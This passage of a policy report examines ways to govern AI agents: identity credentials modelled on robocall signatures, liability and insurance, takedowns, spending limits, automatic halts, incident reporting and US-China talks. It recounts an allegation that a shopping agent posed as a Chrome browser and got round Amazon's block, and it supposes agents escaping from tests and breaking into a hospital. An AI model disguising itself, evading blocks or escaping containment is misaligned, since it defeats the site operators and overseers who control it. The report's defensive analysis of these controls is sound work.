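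Few of them lost the ability to sign calls. STI-GA (2026), the governance authority's annual report, lists only 52 possible matches between the FCC's list and the companies authorised to sign. The authority revoked the tokens of seven, while 99 companies lost theirs that year for unpaid fees. Some of the matched companies had quickly filed again, and others had a second filing under the name of an owner or affiliate. Most companies on the FCC's list apparently had no token to lose, so the small number of revocations doesn't prove that the removals failed. But the additional filings show how hard it is to exclude a business that can operate under several names.

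The number of robocalls has barely changed. Telecompetitor reports that it stayed at roughly 50 to 55 billion a year for five years, with 52.5 billion in 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), there were 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, but the monthly number had risen by more than 15% since October. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of July's calls, and much of the rest was notifications and payment reminders. All these figures are estimates by YouMail, which sells call protection, and they can't show how many calls there would have been without the rules.

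Signatures do carry some information. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A grade and 7.8% of those with a C. However, the grade's reliability depends on the company that gives it, and the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

Many calls also arrive without a signature. TransNexus found signatures on 54.8% of calls in August, the highest share it had recorded. The largest carriers signed 84% of the traffic between them in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025). But the system works only on internet-based phone networks, so callers can avoid it by using smaller carriers with older equipment.

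The FCC also thinks that some companies avoid checking their business partners because the traffic earns them money. It cites an analysis in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of illegal calls, which suggests that getting other companies to drop the worst carriers is more of a problem than finding them. In May 2026 it proposed that every phone company verify who owns the companies that send it calls, monitor their traffic and act on what it finds. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers.

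### Identifying agents and refusing the rest

In a similar system for agents, an issuer would verify who is responsible for an agent and give the agent a digital credential. The agent would sign each request with the credential. A marketplace or payment firm would check the signature and whether the issuer had revoked the credential, then accept, limit or refuse the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends standard agent IDs and model registries, among other measures.

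Some tools for identifying automated programs already exist. The internet company Cloudflare supports Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that lets these programs sign their web requests. Visa announced a related system for shopping agents in October 2025. Payment firms are particularly useful gatekeepers because there are few of them and most fraudsters want money, although some will take cryptocurrency instead.

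A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows how hard it can be for a website to keep out an AI agent. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can shop for its user. In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Amazon alleged that the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity got around the block within a day. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. If a large, identifiable company can get around a block, an anonymous fraudster probably can too.

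A marketplace that refuses unidentified agents too early would turn away mostly honest customers. Similarly, if phone companies had refused every unsigned call in August 2026, they would have blocked about 45% of calls to stop a small minority of robocalls. The marketplace could start by requiring identification for the riskiest actions, such as payments above €1,000, and extend the rule as more agents get credentials.

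A credential also shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether anyone has assessed it. A law could partly address this by requiring large marketplaces to ask for an assessment before they let an agent make binding deals. The marketplaces would also need a reason to check the assessment properly. A marketplace with a 10% commission earns €50 when a dishonest agent sells nonexistent goods for €500, so it gains from careless checks unless it has to refund the buyer. Making it refund buyers after it has received a credible warning would reverse that incentive without making it responsible for every fraud.

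### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a victim a way to recover losses even if no regulator acts. The victim has to find out whose agent caused the harm, prove the case in court and then collect the money. Each step is harder when several agents contributed or the deployer is abroad.

European law covers only part of this. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not at fault. But the rules compensate individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data, so they would not help a company whose purchasing agent overspent, or customers who paid too much because two pricing agents kept prices high. The European Commission proposed another law to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto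 Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of the European Parliament see a gap in protection when developers' experiments harm other businesses.

Insurance can make liability more useful. An insurer asks how a company tests and limits its agents, charges more for risky ones, and compensates victims when the company cannot afford to. If a marketplace requires every agent to have €100,000 of cover from an approved insurer, a victim can claim even when the deployer is a small firm on another continent. The insurer then has a reason to check the deployer, even if no regulator can reach it.

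Interaction failures are hard to insure because they can produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a €100,000 loss. The average cost is €1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed €2 million less than once in 500 years. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a €100 million loss. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Specialist firms have begun to sell separate cover for agents, and at least one tests the agents before insuring them.

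Insurers generally don't pay for a policyholder's deliberate crimes, and a fraudster wouldn't apply honestly. Insurance works best for careless users and for companies that would otherwise risk getting caught.

### Criminal law and takedowns

Criminal law applies to people who don't mind fines, but it usually depends on intent. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes intentional access to a computer without permission. Prosecutors could use it against someone who sends an agent to break into a hospital's computers, but they would struggle to use it against a developer whose agent escapes from a test by accident.

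Even when investigators can't arrest anyone, they can often take away the servers or web addresses that an operation uses. They trace its traffic, get a court order and serve it on the hosting company or domain registry. This can work quickly, but the effect may not last. In May 2025 Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords. The security firm Trend Micro found that Lumma's activity had returned to near its earlier level by July.

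Some hosting companies attract customers by ignoring complaints. The US Treasury sanctioned one of them, Russia's Aeza Group, in July 2025. In November it also sanctioned a British company, saying Aeza was using it to move its infrastructure out of reach, much as removed phone companies continued under an affiliate's name.

An agent running on an open-weight model is even easier to move, because its owner can keep a copy of the weights and restart the agent elsewhere. Takedowns are still worth doing if they burden the attacker more than the investigators. They also give victims time to repair their systems.

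### Limiting the damage

Some dangerous agents will get past every gatekeeper, so it also matters how much harm they can do before someone stops them.

A marketplace can restrict what unknown agents may do, for example by letting a new agent commit to no more than €50 until it has completed 20 deals. A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could still steal €50,000. If the marketplace requires a deposit for each account and keeps it after proven fraud, the fraud becomes unprofitable once the expected loss of the deposit exceeds €50. With an 80% chance of proving the fraud, the deposit has to be more than €62.50. Honest deployers would get it back. A patient fraudster may complete 20 honest deals first, so the limit should rise gradually after that.

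Automatic halts are useful when agents act faster than people can respond, as stock exchanges have found. Suppose a faulty update makes 200 agents each place an unwanted €500 order every minute. A program that stops them after three minutes would limit the orders to €300,000, while a person who takes 45 minutes would let through €4.5 million. Attackers may try to trigger a halt to shut out competitors, so a marketplace should pause the affected group of agents before it pauses everyone. Nobody can stop all agents on the open internet, but the provider of a commercial model can suspend those that run on it.

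Monitoring across organisations helps with failures that no single organisation can see. In the earlier example of the late medicine, neither the hospital's logs nor the supplier's were enough on their own to find the cause. If both agents had recorded the same transaction number, an investigator could have traced the order from one organisation to the next. Each organisation would have to hand over only the records with that number.

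Companies also need to warn each other about incidents, including ones that caused no harm. Aviation has done this since 1976 through a system run by NASA. Pilots and others report near misses, NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for accidental violations that they report promptly. A similar system for AI agents could encourage reports that current laws don't require. It would not help with incidents until someone notices them, and Anthropic took seven months to discover one that happened in January 2026.

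Better cyber defence is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is, or even that there is one. AI has made parts of it cheap. In the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, automated systems found 54 planted software flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved a great deal since then. If open-weight models reach a given hacking ability six or seven months after commercial ones, defenders have about that long to find the flaws and, more importantly, to get everyone to install the repairs. Small companies with old software may not install them in time. Cyber defence also does nothing about high prices or suppliers that lose orders.

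### What the United States and China agreed

A country can't use most of these measures against another government, and it needs foreign help to use them against criminals abroad. The United States and China matter most because they develop the most capable models. Their presidents discussed AI at two summits in late 2026.

Accounts of the first, in Washington in September, differ slightly. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported a new channel for AI safety. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the leaders agreed to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents, but reached no binding agreement. They appear to have committed to work on a channel but did not yet have one in operation.

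The second summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set minimum guardrails and talked about superintelligence without defining it. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Being "involved" could mean choosing each target or approving hundreds of an agent's suggestions in an hour.

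| Subject | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks on AI | Agreed |
| Notification of incidents | Agreed in principle, with no known procedure |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent, with no explanation of how |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed as an aim, with no published content |
| Assessment of agents before deployment | No known agreement |
| Release of model weights | No known agreement |
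| Inspection or penalties | No known agreement |

An incident channel could still be valuable. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick message could explain that the break-in was an accident and help the hospital stop the agent. The developer would have to notice the escape first, and the Chinese government would have to believe the message.

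A stronger agreement would need a shared definition of the dangerous systems, a way to check that both sides comply, and consequences if one doesn't. Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need many chips in known places. Deployed agents are much harder to check because either government could run thousands of them on ordinary servers. The chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, which made an agreement harder to reach. China is also unlikely to welcome chip monitoring by a country that uses chips to hold it back.

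### Privacy, power and open research

Agent identification could become a form of surveillance. If every agent has a permanent ID, marketplaces and payment firms could combine records of what its owner reads, buys and asks about. ID issuers would also hold identity documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' government ID photos through one of its suppliers. The FCC raises the same concern about its own proposals to have phone companies collect copies of owners' identity documents.

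Agent credentials could partly protect privacy the way the phone system does, where a call's signature identifies the phone company and the number but not the person. An agent's credential could identify only the issuer, which would reveal the owner after a court order. Agents could also use a different credential on each site to make tracking harder. That would protect people from marketplaces but not from a careless issuer, so issuers should keep as few documents as they can. Low-risk actions, such as reading a public page, shouldn't need a credential.

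Gatekeepers could also use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to block Perplexity's whether or not it is dangerous. The usual remedies are published criteria, reasons for each refusal, a quick appeal and several competing issuers. These would reduce the problem, but they slow down refusals, and the robocall figures suggest that slow refusals let bad actors return. A sensible compromise is to allow immediate suspension for a few days and require evidence for anything longer.

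Chip controls concentrate power differently, by letting one government decide who can train advanced models. The January rule made some sales to China easier and the November rule made remote access harder, but neither depended on whether the customer's agents were safe. Chip controls serve national security policy and may incidentally slow some dangerous development.

Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and study safety without a company's permission. They also give small firms an alternative to a few large providers. Requiring an assessment before release need not end these benefits if the rule applies only to the most capable models and sets a deadline for a decision. Developers could give outside researchers early access to a restricted model, but the developers would then choose who gets access, which open release avoids.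 The case for delaying release is therefore strongest when tests find a serious new capability that no available model has, and weak when a similar model is already free to download.

### Which measures reach which actors

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. They assume that someone has put each measure in place and enforces it reasonably well.

| Measure | Careless user | Calculating firm | Firm beyond the regulator's reach | Criminal | State |
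|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud controls | Little | Little | Some, if it trains large models | Little | Some, by slowing training |
| Assessment before weights are released | Some | Some | Some, until a similar model is available | Some, until a similar model is available | Little |
| Agent identification and refusal | Strong on marketplaces | Strong on marketplaces | Strong, if it needs the marketplace | Some | Little |
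| Liability and insurance | Some | Strong | Some, if a gatekeeper requires cover | Little | None |
| Criminal law and takedowns | Little | Some | Little | Some, often temporary | Little |
| Limits on unknown agents | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Little |
| Automatic halts | Strong | Strong | Some | Some | Little |
| Shared monitoring and incident reports | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Cyber defence | Some | Some | Some | Strong against hacking | Some |
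| International agreement | Little | Little | Some, if its government enforces it | Some, if governments cooperate | Some, if others can check compliance |
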